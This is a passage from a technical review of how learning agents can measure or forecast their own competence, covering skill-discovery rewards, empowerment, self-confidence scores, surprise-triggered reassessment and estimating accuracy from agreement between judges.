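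A recognisable skill counts as mastered because its code reliably determines what happens. If code 17 sometimes moves the arm to the left of the table and sometimes to the right, where code 18 also moves it, the discriminator cannot reliably identify either code. If code 17 always moves the arm to the left and no other code does, the agent can produce that outcome whenever it chooses. The code then works like a goal and the discriminator like a learned success detector, although nobody has defined success. Competence here is therefore the probability that the discriminator assigns to the true code, which measures the agent's control over an outcome whether or not that outcome is worth having.

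### Counting skills

Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning More Skills through Optimistic Exploration*, convert the average reward into an effective number of skills:

n = 2^(mean reward in bits).

With 64 equally likely codes, −log₂ p(z) is 6 bits. If the discriminator always identifies the code, the reward is 6 bits, which corresponds to 64 distinguishable skills. If it guesses evenly among the codes, the reward is 0 bits, or one skill. If it always gives the true code a probability of 0.5, the reward is −1 + 6 = 5 bits, or 32 skills, as if each code shared its behaviour with one other.

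The count understates the agent's skills more when recognition is uneven. If the discriminator recognises half the codes perfectly and the other half at chance, the mean is (6 + 0)/2 = 3 bits, or 8 skills, although the agent can reliably produce 32 distinct behaviours. For the codes it can't recognise, a better discriminator would rule out the 32 it can and give each of the others a probability of 1/32. This would raise the mean to 3.5 bits, or about 11 skills, with no change in the agent's behaviour.

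An agent that gave every true code a probability of 1/8 would also score 8 skills, without having mastered any. The effective number is useful for comparing training methods, but an agent needs the average for each code to decide which skill to use or practise.

### When exploration looks like incompetence

Suppose one code takes the arm to a part of the table that no other code reaches. The skill is perfectly distinct, so its reward should be 6 bits. But the discriminator has no data from there, and if it spreads its probability evenly over the codes, the reward is 0. Returning to a familiar spot where the discriminator gives the true code a probability of 0.5 would yield 5 bits. Training therefore steers the agent away from the new area, and the discriminator never gets the data it needs to correct its estimate. Strouse and colleagues call this problem pessimistic exploration.

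A low score can mean that two skills overlap, which only changing the policy can fix, or that the discriminator lacks data, which more visits to the same states would fix. Strouse and colleagues separate these causes with DISDAIN (discriminator disagreement intrinsic reward), which trains several discriminators from different random weights. It adds a bonus for their disagreement, equal to the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies.

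Suppose there are two discriminators and two codes. If one discriminator assigns probability 1 to the first code and the other assigns probability 1 to the second, their average prediction is 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0, so the bonus is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If both discriminators predict 50/50 because the skills really overlap, the bonus is 1 − 1 = 0. As data accumulate, the predictions converge and the bonus fades. The bonus changes where the agent goes but doesn't correct the competence estimate, so a distinct skill in a new area still scores as unlearned until the data arrive.

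The first test was Four Rooms, a grid of 104 squares. The agent started in a corner and took 20 steps, enough to finish on any of 103 squares. It had 128 codes, and the discriminator received only the final square. Without a bonus, agents learned fewer than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With DISDAIN, they explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, nearly 90 in the best runs. These results cover the best 10 of 20 runs for each method. A bonus for rarely visited squares also roughly tripled the number of skills, but counting visits is impractical when the states are images. Training several discriminators without the bonus helped only a little.

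Strouse and colleagues then checked whether the extra skills were useful. They gave the discriminator each reachable square as a goal, ran the skill it rated most probable for that square, and recorded whether the agent got there. Agents with more skills reached more of the squares. The number of skills is closely linked to success at reaching goals here because each skill amounts to a destination.

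DISDAIN increased the effective number of skills in 52 of 57 Atari games, tested with 64 codes and three runs per game. The gain was more than 5 skills in 18 games and more than 10 in 6. Random network distillation, a general novelty bonus, increased the number in only 28 games, and the ensemble without the disagreement bonus increased it in 35. To test whether the skills were useful, Strouse and colleagues had the agent switch between them at random and recorded the game score. In a subset of games, they also counted the distinct positions the agent visited during training. DISDAIN improved both measures, which suggests that some of the added skills earn points, though neither measure shows which ones.

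Other methods listed in *COLLIE* (2026) address the same problem by exploring separately to collect varied data, rewarding the agent for visiting a wide range of states, or removing the part of the objective that discourages exploration.

The discriminator can also make the opposite error. *VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) explains that a powerful network can overfit to accidental differences between the untrained skills at the start, and that the agent may then settle on a poor set of skills. One remedy, spectral normalisation, limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input. According to Lintunen, too much of this smoothing would stop the discriminator from telling real skills apart, and research has yet to establish how much is best.

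### Trivial differences

The policy and the discriminator both score better when the code is easy to identify from the states, so training can favour behaviour that does nothing except signal the code. An arm with 64 codes could hold its gripper still at a different height for each one, with the heights a millimetre apart. With precise sensors, the discriminator would identify every code, and the arm would score the full 6 bits without touching a block.

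Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable, which is why they reward random action. The problem has persisted. *SCALAR* (2026) points out that the reward can stop growing once the discriminator separates the skills perfectly, even if they differ only subtly. States with many dimensions give skills more ways to differ without doing anything new, and *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) cites reports of redundant skills, or skills confined to a small area, in such settings.

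Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing the discriminator's inputs. For a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to walk between waypoints, Eysenbach and colleagues gave the discriminator only the position of the ant's centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where they moved the ant. This improved performance on the task, but it also brought in human knowledge about which differences mattered, much as a distance tolerance does in a goal check.

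The measure can also miss forgetting. If code 17 used to make the arm open a drawer and training gradually changes it to make the arm push the drawer shut, the discriminator learns the new association. Its score can stay high throughout, even though the arm can no longer open the drawer. Running a saved copy of the old discriminator on new episodes could reveal the change.

Comparing the skills by a separate measure gives a partial check. Lintunen uses the Vendi Score, which starts from a similarity of 0 to 1 for each pair of skills. The similarities of n skills form an n × n table. After the table is divided by n, its eigenvalues λ add up to 1. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), which ranges from 1 if all the skills are identical to n if no two are at all alike. Two skills with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so they count as about 1.75 skills. In Lintunen's demonstration,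 eight untrained skills scored 2.6, and eight skills trained to be recognisable scored 7.6.

In the demonstration, skills counted as similar to the extent that they visited the same states, so the arm's 64 gripper heights could still count as 64 skills. If similarity were based on distance in metres, they would count as little more than one. Someone still has to decide which differences matter, but that decision is now explicit and separate from the discriminator. Lintunen did not test whether a higher score makes skills more useful for later tasks.

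### Distinct skills and useful skills

Skills can differ greatly from one another and still be useless. Eysenbach and colleagues scored DIAYN's skills on standard tasks not used in training. Some skills for a simulated one-legged hopper hopped or stood for the whole episode and scored at least 1,000, while others fell over immediately and scored below 100. The recognition reward does not favour the better skills, because a distinctive fall earns as much as a distinctive hop. The ant learned to walk in many curved paths, but no skill ran straight ahead, and none scored above the roughly 1,000 that an ant gets for doing nothing.

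The discriminator's score was more informative when Eysenbach and colleagues used it to predict imitation. They gave the agent a recording of the states in another agent's episode, and the agent ran the skill that the discriminator rated most likely to have produced them. Across 600 such tasks, the higher the score, the closer the imitation came to the original. The score was available before the agent acted, so a user could decline attempts that were likely to fail. However, the recordings came from other DIAYN runs and showed the same kind of behaviour that the agent had learned, so the test is weaker evidence about imitating a person or performing an ordinary task.

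Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, tested how useful learned skills were on a simulated four-legged robot. They compared DIAYN with METRA, which rewards skills for moving far in different directions through a learned map where distance reflects travel time. They trained one version of each method with position and turning treated together, and another with them as separate factors, each with its own part of the skill code. They also tried combining METRA for position with DIAYN for turning. A second policy then learned to choose among the finished skills to reach random targets up to 15 metres away.

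| Skills | Spread in position | Spread in turning | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 0.39 | 1.07 | 3.4% |
| DIAYN, separate factors | 1.36 | 1.81 | 3.9% |
| METRA | 9.83 | 0.21 | 30.0% |
| METRA, separate factors | 8.84 | 0.27 | 9.0% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning | 8.78 | 1.03 | 79.7% |
| Hand-tuned walking controller | – | – | 87.1% |

Spread is the standard deviation of the average states that the skills produce. The DIAYN skills with separate factors varied most in turning, yet the robot ran out of time in 96% of episodes because these skills hardly took it anywhere. The METRA skills with separate factors did cover ground, but the robot's body hit something in 59% of episodes. The 79.7% result has a standard deviation of 42 percentage points, so its difference from the hand-tuned controller means little, but the gap to both DIAYN versions is large. Cathomen and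 colleagues also warn that when a method does badly on one factor, its score on another can be inflated, so a high average for one aspect of behaviour may hide a failure elsewhere.

How recognisable a skill is also doesn't show whether it is safe. Cathomen and colleagues added a hand-designed reward for stable posture and gentle movement. The robot's thighs made unwanted contact in about 4% of time steps without this reward and 0.03% with it. The reward also made the skills more recognisable, so safety and distinctness need not conflict.

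In the same work, when the agent kept one code for a whole episode during training, it tended to lock into that behaviour and ignore a new code during use. Ordinary recognition tests would miss this failure because each skill was recognisable from the start of an episode, even though the agent could not switch to it mid-episode. Drawing new codes during training episodes made switching smoother.

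Researchers now often evaluate skills by how much of the environment they cover and how much they help with later tasks. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026), for example, samples 48 skill codes, runs each one, and records the fraction of grid cells that the robot visits. It then trains a second policy to use the skills on predefined tasks. Measuring coverage reveals when an arm barely moves, but a robot that wanders at random can also cover a lot of ground without controlling where it goes. Performance on later tasks is a better test of usefulness, but measuring it requires goals, which skill discovery did not use.

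*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) reviews five earlier methods and concludes that the useful structure in their skills came from an additional source, such as recorded human motion or a task reward. Its own method uses competitive games. On this view, mutual information organises behaviours into a set the agent can choose from, but their usefulness has to come from another source.

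A similar division appears in language models. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put a strategy number before each mathematics problem and rewarded the model when its answer was more probable under that number than on average across all the numbers. The method calculates these probabilities exactly, so it needs no discriminator. Combined with a reward for correct answers, this raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, by 3.4% on average for one 7-billion-parameter model, with no loss of single-attempt accuracy. Another model got worse. For two models, pass@k could rise even without correct answers in training, because distinct attempts are less likely to repeat the same mistake, although their distinctness does not show which attempt is right.

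### Choosing which skill to practise

If recognition is used as a measure of competence, an agent could also use it to decide what to practise. Variational Intrinsic Control, an earlier method, learned its distribution over skill codes by maximising the same reward that trained the skills, so the codes that the discriminator already recognised got more practice and the others fell further behind. Eysenbach and colleagues derived that, for a given set of skills, the distribution that maximises this reward selects each code in proportion to exp(E[log q(z|s)]). A code with a steady recognition probability of 0.9 therefore gets nine times as much practice as one at 0.1.

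When the agent learned how often to practise each code, it soon practised only a few. Eysenbach and colleagues measured this collapse with the exponential of the practice distribution's entropy, which fell roughly tenfold from 50. They also call this measure the "effective number of skills", but it counts the codes the agent practises, whereas Strouse and colleagues count those it can make recognisable. DIAYN avoids the collapse by having the agent practise every code equally often, so the agent spends as much time on settled skills as on improving ones.

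Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, choose codes by how much practising them reduces the discriminator's error. At each step, the error for the code in use is 1 − q(z|s), where q(z|s) is the probability the discriminator assigns to that code in the current state. The error for every other code is the probability the discriminator wrongly assigns to it. The method subtracts the recent average error from an earlier average, takes the mean over all codes, and credits the result to the code the agent was practising. A softmax then converts these progress values into practice probabilities, and a lower temperature favours codes with more progress more strongly. At a temperature of 0.1, a code with progress 0.1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times as much practice, and at 0.3 about 1.4 times.

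In three simulated environments, with 20 codes and five runs each, the practice distribution did not collapse. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the skills also became distinguishable sooner than with equal practice. The evidence for this faster learning is a visual comparison of plotted episodes, and Lintunen and colleagues say they lacked a good measure of diversity for choosing their settings. They use signed learning progress, which gives no priority to skills the agent is forgetting, and leave absolute progress to future work.

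The progress measure may also show some progress when neither the policy nor the discriminator has learned anything. In Half-Cheetah, the agent follows one code for an episode of 1,000 steps, and in the comparison above, the method calculated progress as the average error over the first 100 steps minus the average over roughly the last 100. Skills that start from the same position usually become easier to tell apart as the agent moves away from it, so the error could fall for that reason alone. Comparing the same steps across different episodes would avoid this.

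### Empowerment

Empowerment measures an agent's control over its surroundings without a list of skills. It is the largest mutual information the agent could achieve between its actions and the states that follow. If the agent can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. *Empowerment as a Task-Agnostic Measure of Domain Competence* (Edge, 2021) proposes it as a way to forecast how competent a person or a program could become in a domain. Eysenbach and colleagues interpret the objective of their method, DIAYN, as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are whole skills.

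Empowerment is a maximum, so it describes what an agent could control if it chose its actions optimally. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) instead measures effective empowerment, which is based on the actions the agent's current policy takes. For each state, effective empowerment is the mutual information between the agent's next action and the state a random number of steps later. The agent's score is the average of these values over the states it visits.

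Their estimator, EELMA, converts text observations into lists of numbers and learns to pick out the true later observation from among decoys. It does this once from the current observation alone and once with the action included, and estimates effective empowerment from the improvement. In small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where Song and colleagues could calculate the true values, these had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the estimates. Effective empowerment also correlated strongly with average task performance across text games, web browsing and tool use. The estimator uses no goals or rewards, although the agents that produced the data did have goals.

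If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, knowing the action adds no information, and effective empowerment is zero. An expert that pursued one goal perfectly by the same route every time would therefore score no higher than an agent that always pressed the same useless button. The measure can reveal skill only if the agent's behaviour varies, as it does when the agent pursues many goals. The theoretical link between effective empowerment and performance also assumes that rewards are spread evenly over states, whereas in most real tasks a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest.

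Empowerment depends on an agent's surroundings as well as its ability. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of two agents in separate locked rooms, where the one with a key has more empowerment because it could reach more states. If the arm's empowerment fell, an observer could not tell from the number alone whether the arm had forgotten a skill or a drawer had jammed. Empowerment also depends on how the states are represented. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) warns that an agent maximising empowerment may specialise in the quirks of the state representation its designers impose.

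## Can an agent forecast its success from a model of itself and its task?

MAGELLAN learns to predict success from the outcomes of earlier episodes, but an agent with a model of its task can estimate its competence by simulating an attempt before making it. The agent starts the model in the current situation, lets its own policy choose the actions, and samples possible outcomes. After many runs, the share that meet the goal is an estimate of competence. This method needs no labels for individual attempts, but someone still has to define success.

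Simulated runs use few resources, so an agent can make far more of them than real attempts and quickly reduce chance error. At a success rate of 90%, an estimate from 10,000 runs has a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points. However, this standard error applies to the success rate inside the agent's model, which may differ from the real rate.

### Five sources of confidence

*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) defines self-confidence as an agent's perceived ability to achieve its assigned goals, given its uncertainty about the world, its state, and its own reasoning and execution. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) calculates confidence values automatically, whereas in an earlier version of the idea, human experts set them by hand for each system.

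*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) develops the framework for tasks written as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process specifies the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. A solver is the algorithm that computes a policy from this specification. In the paper's running example, a doughnut delivery truck has to cross a road network while avoiding a motorcycle gang that steals doughnuts.

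| Factor | What it measures | Question for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | How simulated outcomes compare with a required standard | Will it usually arrive on time and avoid the gang? |
| Solver quality | How the policy compares with one from a more powerful solver | Does it plan far enough ahead? |
| Model quality | How well predictions match observations | Do the roads and the gang behave as predicted? |
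| Alignment quality | How well the task description matches what the user wants | Do the rewards reflect the dispatcher's priorities? |
| Past experience | What earlier attempts at similar tasks suggest | Have trucks failed on these roads before? |

Israelsen and colleagues give full calculations for only the first two factors. The usual statistical tests of model quality require records of real journeys, which the truck lacks before its first delivery on a new road network. Alignment is even harder to assess, because no straightforward test shows whether the chosen states and rewards cover everything the user cares about. Past experience can supply facts that the model lacks, for example that the gang now waits in ambush to save fuel.

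### From simulated deliveries to a score

Suppose the truck earns 2,000 points for arriving, loses 2,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for every step on the road. The dispatcher sets the required total at zero, so a delivery meets the standard only if it takes no more than 20 steps. The truck then simulates ten deliveries:

| Simulated result | Runs | Total points per run |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives after 8 steps | 6 | +1,200 |
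| Arrives after 24 steps | 1 | −400 |
| Meets the gang after 5 steps | 3 | −2,500 |

Outcome assessment weighs the average amount above the standard, U, against the average amount below it, L. Both averages cover all ten runs:

U = (6 × 1,200)/10 = 720

L = (400 + 3 × 2,500)/10 = 790

In its simplest form, the score is

(U − L)/(U + L) = −70/1,510 ≈ −0.05.

The score ranges from −1, when every run falls short of the standard, to 1, when every run exceeds it. The truck arrives on time in six of the ten runs, but its score is slightly negative because each capture loses more than an on-time arrival gains.

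If only the frequency of success matters, the same formula can use the shares of runs above and below the standard, which gives (0.6 − 0.4)/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.2. This score equals 2p − 1, where p is the simulated probability of success, so a reader can convert it back to a competence of 0.6. The score weighted by points cannot be converted this way, and it also does not show the size of the stakes. An even chance of gaining or losing 1 point scores 0, and so does an even chance of gaining or losing 1,000.

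On one map, Israelsen and colleagues simulated 10,000 deliveries with the best possible policy. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck arrived, and the score was negative. Since no policy could do better on average, the low score reflected the difficulty of the map. On other maps, the score rose with the number of escape routes.

The scores also helped people decide when to rely on the truck. Israelsen and colleagues describe an online experiment in which 255 people approved or cancelled simulated deliveries. Those who saw both the outcome assessment and solver quality scores completed more deliveries on average than those who saw only one or neither.

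### Separating a hard task from a poor plan

A low outcome score can also come from a solver that has not converged. Israelsen and colleagues simulated a policy from such a solver on a map with many escape routes, and every run ended below zero. The score of −1 was correct for that policy, but more computing time would have improved the policy, whereas it would not help on a map with no way through.

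Solver quality distinguishes the two cases by comparing the agent's solver with a trusted one that is too slow to run on the truck. It compares the spread of total rewards under each, using the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The signed difference is

M = ± H × √(gap between the two mean rewards / range of rewards across tasks),

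with a plus sign if the agent's solver earns more. The square root prevents trivial gaps from counting as large ones. For example, two solvers that almost always earn 1 and 2 points have an H close to 1. If rewards across tasks run from −1,000 to 1,000, the square root is about 0.02, so M is also about 0.02. An S-shaped function then converts M to a score between 0 and 2, where 1 means the solvers are equally good.

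The truck cannot run the trusted solver on each new map, so Israelsen and colleagues trained two neural networks on 341 random road networks to predict the mean and spread of the solver's rewards. They also compared solvers without these predictions, varying how many steps ahead the truck planned. On a network with 13 intersections, planning 6 to 10 steps ahead worked about as well as the trusted solver, which planned 9. On a network with 45 intersections, the trusted solver planned 25 steps ahead, and only the solvers that planned 22 and 28 steps came close to its performance. A truck that judged its planning by its record on the small network would be overconfident on the large one.

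### Reassessing when predictions fail

A forecast that an agent makes by simulating a trip before departure becomes outdated if the road changes. The agent could repeat the simulation at every step, but this wastes computing time when nothing important has happened. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) uses a quick statistical test to decide when to repeat it.

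Their method saves the predictions from the first simulation and compares them with what the agent observes at each step. The surprise index is the total predicted probability of all observations less likely than the actual one. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance of seeing no craters, 30% for one, 14% for two, 5% for three and 1% for four. If the robot sees two craters, the index is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. If it sees three, the index is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot would run a new simulation from its current position after seeing three craters, but not after seeing two.

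In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to deliver cargo to one of three destinations on a 50 × 50 grid. Hitting too many craters broke the robot, and dust zones disturbed its movements. It could detect both within 10 squares. Conlon and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a destination, with 100 attempts for each in each environment:

- The robot chose at random.
- It chose the destination with the highest forecast confidence at the start.
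- It made the same choice, but reassessed and could change destination whenever the surprise index for craters or dust fell below 0.05.

When the obstacles stayed in place, the single forecast and event-triggered reassessment both produced more deliveries than random choice (p ≤ 0.0001), with no difference between the two. When the obstacles moved at step 10 without the robot's knowledge, event-triggered reassessment produced more deliveries than the single forecast (p < 0.0001) or random choice (p = 0.0001). The overall test results, F(2, 297) = 43.5 with fixed obstacles and 44.1 with moving ones, imply that the choice of method accounted for about 23% of the variation in outcomes in each environment.

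A second experiment used a single destination. In 100 episodes, obstacles appeared at step 10 and vanished at step 30, and in another 100 the order was reversed. The robot's confidence tracked the changes in both directions, so the method can also detect when a task has become easier.

These results come from a favourable setting. The robot's model copied the environment, including its rules of movement, and lacked only the obstacles the robot had not yet seen. The robot watched for exactly those obstacles and could add them to its model as soon as they came into view.

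In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) tested the method on a robot driving through a 4 × 10 metre area in a detailed simulator. They measured model quality, the third FaMSeC factor, by the lowest surprise index among the robot's position coordinates. Over 20 runs per condition, this index averaged 0.88 when the model was accurate, 0.16 when an unmodelled patch of ground disturbed the robot's movement, and 0.08 when an unmodelled wall blocked the path.

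The threshold determines how much computing the robot does. Each surprise check took 0.003 seconds, while a full reassessment of ten simulated runs took about 46 seconds. Across seven thresholds from 0 to 1, higher thresholds brought the confidence reports closer to those produced by reassessing at every step with the same simulator (correlation with error −0.75), but required more computing (correlation 0.86). The experiment therefore measures how well the shortcut reproduces the full forecast, but not how well either predicts real success.

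### Learning the self-model

FaMSeC needs a model that can simulate the whole task, which many learning agents lack. In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) train a self-model that predicts directly whether a proposed course of action will succeed. The agent then favours actions with a high predicted chance of success. Training requires the outcomes of earlier attempts, which the environment's goal check provides.

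The first version controls a simulated robot arm in Meta-World, a collection of manipulation tasks. It builds on Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement learning agent with a learned world model. Valiente and Pilly added five outputs that predict whether the arm will have succeeded by the end of each fifth of the episode. When choosing an action, the agent adjusts its internal representation of the situation to raise these predictions, then takes the action its policy selects for the adjusted representation.

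MUSE and Dreamer-v3 each trained on ten tasks, then had 20 episodes to adapt to each of ten new ones. MUSE solved seven of the new tasks and Dreamer-v3 solved none. MUSE's forecasts of its own success were right 92% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.95. Dreamer-v3 makes no explicit forecast of success, so Valiente and Pilly used its prediction of future reward instead, which was right 39% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.63.

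The gap in accuracy exaggerates MUSE's advantage. Valiente and Pilly counted a Dreamer-v3 prediction as a forecast of success if it was above the median, so half of its predictions counted as success no matter how rare success was. AUROC avoids this problem, but differences in difficulty between the ten tasks may account for part of the 0.95.

The second version uses a language model with 7 billion parameters in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At each step, the language model generates five possible continuations, and a separate network estimates each one's chance of success. The agent then takes the first action from the continuation with the highest estimate. In one example, the agent had found a bowl it needed to clean. Continuations that took the bowl from the cabinet again scored 0.63 and 0.64, while one that went to the sink scored 0.87.

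Valiente and Pilly trained the agent on 140 tasks and tested it on 134 new ones, before and after it practiced each for five episodes. They compared it with ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions, and Reflexion, which also writes notes for itself after each episode.

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of MUSE's forecasts | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| MUSE success rate | 84% | 90% |
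| Reflexion success rate | 45% | 51% |
| ReAct success rate | 35% | 35% |

On unfamiliar tasks, the forecasts were only moderately informative until the agent had seen some real outcomes, but MUSE already had most of its lead before then. After practice, the forecasts were much better, yet MUSE gained only as much as Reflexion, six percentage points. Valiente and Pilly had also fine-tuned MUSE's language model on successful episodes, which probably explains part of the lead, so the experiment doesn't show how much the self-model contributed.

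An agent that chooses the plan with the highest predicted score will also overestimate that plan, on average. If five plans are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest score will be about 0.12 too high on average.

### What the model leaves out

Errors in an agent's model carry over into its forecast. Suppose the delivery truck succeeds in 90% of simulated runs, but its model omits a flood that blocks the route on 30% of days. Its real success rate is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. More simulated runs will only estimate the wrong figure more precisely. Comparing the truck's solver with a trusted one won't help either, because both plan with the same faulty model.

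Surprise tests partly solve this problem because they compare the model with the world. If the truck sees the water early enough, it can update its map and choose another road. But as Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can detect at most what its designers built it to look for. A robot that monitors only its position will not notice that its cargo is spoiling. It will also miss an obstacle that has no effect until the end, such as a locked gate at the destination, because every observation on the way matches the prediction.

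The test can miss errors even in the quantities it monitors. Conlon and colleagues check each variable separately, so a combination the model never predicted can pass if each value is normal on its own. Suppose half the simulated runs take the robot to the north-west corner of a room and half to the south-east. If the robot ends up in the north-east corner, neither coordinate is unusual, so the test can miss the error.

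Vague predictions also make the test less sensitive to small errors in the model, though they reduce false alarms. If the predicted spread of a robot's position were exactly right, the lowest index across the coordinates would average no more than 0.5. In the 2024 experiment, it averaged 0.88 with an accurate model, which suggests that the predictions were much wider than the robot's actual deviations.

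The test also depends on the agent perceiving its situation correctly. If the agent misreads an observation as what it expected, it will not be surprised, even though its prediction was wrong. Yang and colleagues found that multimodal models often reported progress when nothing had changed, and that these mistakes distorted the models' forecasts of the final result and raised their confidence.

An agent can notice an error without learning its cause. In one of the 2024 conditions, the robot could not sense the ground that was disturbing its movement. A reassessment there would start from the robot's true position but use the same faulty model, so the robot could remain overconfident. When Conlon and colleagues measured how accurate reassessment was, they gave the robot a sensor that could detect this ground.

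A surprise test also cannot detect a mistaken goal. If the truck has the wrong address, its trip can go exactly as predicted and still fail. Alignment quality is meant to cover this case, but it is one of the factors that still lack a complete method of calculation.

*Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) describes a robot that checks whether its current environment is familiar. If it is, the robot estimates its competence from earlier experience there and in similar places. Otherwise, it asks a person how competent it is, so it still relies on an external label where its own evidence is weakest. The familiarity check can also fail when a place looks familiar but differs in something the robot does not measure.

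## What can agreement between attempts reveal without an answer key?

An agent with no goal check and nobody to ask can still answer the same question several times and compare the results. If two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, one of them is wrong. If they match, they could both be right or both be wrong. To estimate accuracy from agreement, the agent must assume something about how errors arise. The simplest assumption is that errors are independent, which is easiest to examine with separate judges before turning to one agent's repeated attempts.

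### Three judges

Suppose three judges answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. A judge could be a person, a program or a single attempt by an agent. Judge 1 is right with probability p₁, whether the true answer is yes or no, and the judges make their mistakes independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate of the first two is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

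Now let b = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. Substituting p = (1 + b)/2 gives

2a₁₂ − 1 = b₁b₂.

The other two pairs have equations of the same form. Multiplying the two that include judge 1 and dividing by the third leaves one unknown:

b₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1).

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%, the products b₁b₂, b₁b₃ and b₂b₃ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so b₁ = 0.8. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives b₂ = 0.6 and b₃ = 0.4. The judges' accuracies are therefore 90%, 80% and 70%.

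The values −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 fit equally well and correspond to accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. Collecting more unmarked answers cannot show which set of values is correct, because swapping every judge's accuracy for its error rate leaves the agreement rates unchanged. The usual remedy is to assume that most judges do better than chance, though marking a few questions would also work.

The method also needs about seven times as many questions as marking the answers would to reach the same precision. With 1,000 questions, the estimate for judge 1 has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if someone marked the answers.

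### When errors overlap

If the three judges are copies of one program, they always agree. Each product is then 1, so b₁² = 1 × 1/1 = 1, and the formula returns an accuracy of 100% whether the program is right on 95% of the questions or on 55%.

Partial copying distorts the result in a less obvious way. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are copies, judge 3 is independent of them, and each is right 70% of the time. The copies agree on everything, and each agrees with judge 3 on 58% of the questions. The formula then puts the copies' accuracy at 100% and judge 3's at 58%. An assessor that relied on these figures would discard the only judge that could reveal the copies' mistakes.

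Sometimes the formula returns an impossible value, which at least shows that an assumption has failed. For example, agreement rates of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80 would give judge 1 an accuracy of about 102%. Three identical judges produce no such warning, because they always agree and the formula gives each of them an accuracy of 100%, which is possible.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, tried to relax the assumption of independence. They start from an equation that holds for any two judges on yes-or-no questions:

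a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the judges' error rates and e₁₂ is the share of questions on which both are wrong. If errors are independent, e₁₂ = e₁e₂ and the three-judge solution follows. Otherwise, three judges have seven unknown error rates (three for single judges, three for pairs and one for all three together) but only four agreement rates. Many solutions fit, and the method chooses the one in which errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow.

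This helps when errors overlap a little, but it cannot detect copying. If three judges are copies of one another, the equations require only that their error rates be equal, and any shared rate satisfies them. The method picks the solution closest to independence, which is an error rate of zero, so it again estimates 100% accuracy.

One test case was the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that sorts noun phrases into categories such as cities and foods. Its classifiers use different evidence, such as spelling, where an ending like "burgh" suggests a city, or surrounding words, such as "mayor of". Classifiers that use different evidence are less likely to make the same mistake. On two data sets, the estimated accuracies came within a few percentage points of the true ones.

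A later comparison was less favourable to the 2014 method. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) tested it on two further sets of NELL categories, with six classifiers and about 554,000 noun phrases. The method scored 0.260 and 0.350 on the paper's measure of the gap between estimated and true error rates, where lower is better. Treating the majority answer as correct scored 0.238 and 0.303.

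Their new method, which uses logical links between questions as well as agreement on each one, scored 0.152 and 0.180. If the classifiers all label a phrase as both a city and an animal, at least one label must be wrong. Such a contradiction can reveal an error that all the classifiers share, which agreement on a single question cannot do. Someone has to supply the rule that nothing is both a city and an animal, but the same rule applies to any number of phrases.

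### When accuracy depends on the answer

The three-judge formula also assumes that each judge is equally accurate whichever of the two answers is correct. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) argue that the 2014 solution for independent judges is incorrect because it overlooks this assumption.

Suppose the true answer is yes for half the questions and no for the rest. Each of three judges is right on 90% of the yes questions and 50% of the no questions, so each has an overall accuracy of 70%. Among questions with the same true answer, the judges err independently. Two judges then agree on 82% of the yes questions and 50% of the no questions, or 66% overall. The formula gives b² = 0.32 and an accuracy of about 78%, which is eight points too high. The judges are all weaker on the no questions, so their errors coincide more often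 than their overall error rates would predict.

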